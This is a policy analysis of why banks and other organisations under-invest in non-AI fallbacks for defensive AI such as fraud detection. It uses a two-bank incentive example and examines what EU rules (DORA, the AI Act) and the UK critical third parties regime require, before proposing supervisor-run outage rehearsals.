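Limits are also less useful when the harm is immediate and permanent. Segmentation can reduce how many medical records an intruder reaches, but nobody can take back the ones the intruder copies. A cap on messages from new accounts slows a spam campaign, but it doesn't stop a violent livestream from an old account. Platforms would still need to detect the livestream quickly, and moderators couldn't watch every stream.

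Hardened systems also need to be patched quickly. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, a company that takes weeks to install patches is exposed, however well it designed its network. It can automate patching without AI, but must then guard against a faulty update reaching every machine at once.

Scams that persuade customers to move their own money are the hardest for these backups to stop. A customer who believes she is moving her savings to safety will log in with her secure key, stay within the transfer limit and wait out the delay, so the delay protects her only if someone she trusts talks to her before it ends.

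## Incentives and rules for keeping backups

An organisation may not build a backup that is worth more than it costs, because it receives only part of the benefit. When a bank keeps payments moving during an AI outage, people get their wages on time, shops make their sales and other banks have fewer frightened customers, but none of them helps pay for the backup.

### Two banks that both gain and both refuse

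Suppose two banks use the same AI fraud-detection service, which has a 2% chance each year of failing for several days. A backup costs a bank £3 million a year. In an outage, one bank's backup would save that bank £100 million, the other bank £75 million (because payments between them keep moving and fewer customers panic) and the public £50 million. The numbers are invented.

Averaged over good and bad years, the backup is worth £2 million a year to the bank that pays for it, £1.5 million to the other bank and £1 million to the public. Society gets £4.5 million of benefit for £3 million, but the bank that pays loses £1 million. If each bank's backup has these effects whatever the other bank does, their average yearly profits change as follows:

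| | Bank B keeps a backup | Bank B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps a backup** | A gains £0.5m, B gains £0.5m | A loses £1m, B gains £1.5m |
| **Bank A doesn't** | A gains £1.5m, B loses £1m | No change |

Bank A is £1 million better off without a backup whatever Bank B does, and the same is true for B. So neither keeps one, although both would be better off if both did. Competition strengthens this incentive, because a bank without a backup can use the £3 million it saves to cut fees and win customers from a rival that keeps one.

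A rule that requires banks to keep backups helps only if the chance of an outage is between about 1.3% and 3% a year. If the chance were higher, each bank would buy a backup out of self-interest. If it were lower, a backup would cost more than it was worth, even to society as a whole.

Managers may also judge the risk over too short a period. If the chance of an outage is 2% a year, the chance of having none in ten years is 82%, so a manager who cuts the backup will probably leave the job with a record of saving money.

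### Liability, insurance and reputation

Liability can give a bank some of the missing incentive. If each bank had to compensate the public for the £50 million of harm it causes, a backup would be worth £3 million a year to the bank, just enough to cover the cost. The bank would still ignore the £75 million it could save its rival. Some harm is also hard to prove. A customer can show that her rent was late, but a fraud victim can't easily show that a well-practised investigator would have stopped the payment.

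An insurer could charge a lower premium to a bank that has a tested backup. But a bank has less reason to keep a backup if its policy pays out with or without one. Failures that hit all the insured banks at once are also hard to insure. If 1,000 banks share a detector with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a failure costs each of them £50 million, an insurer that charges the average loss collects £500 million a year. When the detector fails, the insurer owes £50 billion, which is 100 years of premiums. It would therefore have good reason to limit its cover for such losses or refuse to cover them.

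Reputation works best as an incentive to keep backups when one bank fails and its rivals don't. If they all fail, customers have nowhere better to go and every bank can blame the supplier. But a bank that stayed open through a shared outage would stand out, and some companies already advertise such resilience. Form3, a payments technology company, says it runs on several cloud providers so that payments keep moving when one has trouble (The Paypers, *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, 2026). This protects against losing a cloud provider, but customers can't easily tell how Form3 would cope with a fault in its own software.

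### What EU law asks of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), governs how financial firms manage their computer systems and technology suppliers, and would normally cover a hosted fraud model. *Recital 158* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that financial firms' existing duties to manage risk apply when they use AI.

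Several of DORA's provisions deal with backups, but a bank could comply with each of them without a fallback that works without AI:

| Provision | What it requires | How a bank could comply using only AI |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Continuity plans, tested at least once a year | Test a switch to a second copy of the fraud model |
| Article 12 | Redundant computing capacity adequate for the firm's needs | Keep that second copy in another data centre |
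| Article 28 | Tested plans for leaving a supplier of important services | Plan a move to another supplier's model |
| Article 29 | An assessment of whether a new contract creates too much reliance on one supplier | Weigh the alternatives, then sign anyway |

A second copy of the model protects a bank from a fire at the first data centre, but not from a scam that the model can't recognise, since both copies miss it.

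An exit plan must allow the firm to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service, and must prepare it either to use another supplier or to bring the work in-house. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working. The transition period would help a bank in a commercial dispute, but not in a shutdown like the one on the evening of 12 June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. The requirements also cover only services that support a "critical or important" function, and the bank is the first to assess whether a service does.

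The concentration rule covers a bank's own contracts, so a bank with one contract for fraud detection might pass easily even if 500 other banks had signed the same contract with the same supplier. Supervisors can spot this overlap more easily, because every firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and provide it on request. Contracts must also specify whether the supplier may subcontract important work, which could help supervisors discover that several products depend on one base model.

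Other parts of DORA come closer to requiring defenses that work without AI. Article 9 calls for strong authentication, limits on who can reach systems and data, and networks that a firm can instantly cut off or divide.

Article 15 required the EU's financial supervisors to write detailed rules for continuity tests. The tests had to account for a function whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level", the failure of a supplier and, where relevant, political risks in the supplier's country. That would cover both a fraud model that gets worse unnoticed and a government order to withdraw it. A supervisor would therefore already have a legal basis for asking banks to rehearse either event.

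DORA also has one rule that requires an independent backup. Central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns shares and bonds, must have a staffed second processing site far enough away to have "a distinct risk profile". Lawmakers could similarly require fraud detection systems to have a fallback that doesn't share the AI's main causes of failure. A distant second site wouldn't meet that requirement if it ran the same model.

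### The UK's critical third parties

The UK can regulate suppliers to financial firms as well as the firms themselves. A 2023 law lets HM Treasury designate a supplier to the financial sector as "critical" (HM Treasury, 2024). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for that supplier, demand information from it and investigate it.

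The UK regime's rules came into force on 1 January 2025. As the first anniversary approached, MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that the Treasury still hadn't designated any suppliers, despite warnings from lawmakers. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. By then EU supervisors had designated 19 suppliers under DORA, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

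On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the number to remain small.

Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). These requirements could make an outage like CrowdStrike's less likely or shorter, but they don't give a bank anything to use while the outage lasts. Banks remain responsible for their own contingency planning under separate rules, according to the regulators' announcement in EIN Presswire's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

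Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the nine. The four cloud companies sell access to AI models, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, such as what Wraight calls "certain technology platforms". It is therefore unclear whether a fraud agent running on a model in one of those clouds would benefit from this oversight. Even if it did, British regulators couldn't make a supplier defy an order from its own government.

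### What the AI Act requires and when

The AI Act's main technical requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and override or stop the system. This could help an investigator question a wrong answer, but the article doesn't require that she be able to do the work herself after stopping the system.

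Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Suppliers "may" achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*), so a backup is one permitted method but is not required. *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its own operation safely. A fraud filter that switched itself off when it detected a fault would fit this description, but the bank would still need something to use in its place.

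These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

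### The exemptions for fraud and cyber defence

These duties will probably not apply to most defensive AI even after the dates pass. Annex III treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (Springlex, 2024).

This exception applies to only one category, so it doesn't exempt fraud detection from the whole Act. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, which might include a tool that looks for benefit fraud. But no category clearly covers a bank's ordinary card-fraud filter, and there is no category for content moderation.

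The EU AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover AI used only for cyber defence. Annex III of the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. The European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude these components, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

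A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't have the force of an article, and one of the articles could support the opposite reading. The Omnibus added a sentence that counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The failure of an intrusion detector that protects a water treatment plant's controls might do that. A lawyer could argue either side, though the recital addresses cybersecurity directly and the new sentence doesn't. A product that both detects intruders and controls water pressure would be less likely to qualify for the exclusion, because its purpose isn't solely cybersecurity.

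Removing these exemptions would have a limited effect on backups, because neither Article 14 nor Article 15 requires a fallback without AI. It would require suppliers to declare how accurate their systems are and design them with automation bias in mind, which could reduce losses while the AI is working (L1). Losses when the AI is gone (L2) would depend on other rules, mainly DORA for a bank in the EU. DORA does not cover water companies or online platforms.

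One duty in the AI Act applies to every kind of defensive AI. Organisations that use AI must support their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Knowing how a fraud model works is useful, but it is a different skill from finding fraud without one.

### Rehearsing the loss of an AI service

It isn't clear whether any supervisor has run an exercise in which banks lose an AI service. Firms mostly run DORA's yearly tests themselves, and a bank that chooses its own scenario can choose one it expects to handle well.

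A supervisor could also test whether the banks' shared backups are sufficient when every bank needs them at once, which no bank can test alone. Suppose 50 banks each have a contract with the same agency for emergency investigators, and the agency has enough staff for five of them. All 50 would pass if they held their tests in different weeks, but 45 would get no investigators if the supervisor made them all go without their AI on the same morning.

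The exercise could use a past day's payments, so it wouldn't interrupt live ones. The supervisor would choose the day and compare how much fraud each bank stopped and how many genuine payments it held up.

A second version could test whether anyone notices a silent failure. The supervisor would make a copy of the model worse and give its results to a team that believed it was checking the real one. If the team took three weeks to raise the alarm, the bank would learn that criminals might have roughly three weeks before anyone reacted.

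### The case against requiring backups

The simplest objection to requiring every financial firm to keep a fallback is the cost. The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, according to DORA's recitals. If each spent €100,000 a year on a fallback, the total would be €2.2 billion. To be worthwhile, the rule would have to prevent that much harm in an average year, for example by preventing one €44 billion disaster every 20 years. Many of those firms are small, and some don't handle payments. Applying the rule only to the 500 firms whose failure would hurt others most would cost €50 million a year, which is much easier to justify.

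Firms may also comply only on paper. Inspectors can more easily check that a plan exists than that it would work. Sweden's banks met their target for access to cash even when many cash machines were out of service, and many US Navy crews skipped their required star calculations. A bank could run its yearly test as a discussion, agree that everyone would follow the plan, and record a success.

A mandate can also take money away from better defences. In the earlier example, a new login system saved a bank 1.9 units a year more than a backup did. If the bank could afford only one, a rule requiring the backup would leave it worse off. The backup might still be better for society if it spared customers and other firms enough harm. But a regulator would have to know how large that harm is to be sure, and it probably knows less about the bank's own losses than the bank does.

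A detailed rule could create a new shared weakness. If every bank had to hold payments above £1,000 during an outage, criminals would send payments of £999 through all of them. Banks that designed their own fallbacks would be harder to exploit all at once, although some would design them badly.

The AI Act imposed duties before anyone had worked out how to meet them. According to the Omnibus, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". A general duty to keep a fallback could create the same problem, because there is no agreed standard for how many attacks a fallback should stop.

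Regulators could instead make banks hold more capital against the risk. According to DORA's recitals, earlier EU laws often took this approach to technology risk. DORA shifted towards rules on detection and recovery. Extra capital helps a bank survive its losses. It also gives the bank a reason to improve if the amount depends on how well the bank copes without AI. But the capital itself doesn't screen payments during an outage or get wages to people sooner.

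These objections are stronger against a rule that tells every firm which backup to keep than against one that makes the most important firms show, on a day the supervisor picks, what they can still stop with the AI off. A firm could meet that standard with trained people, fixed rules, better login security or some mixture, but would struggle to meet it with a document alone. Firms would still need a reason to act on a bad result. Publishing the results would put their reputations at stake, but it would also show criminals which banks to attack, so the supervisor would need the power to order improvements in private.
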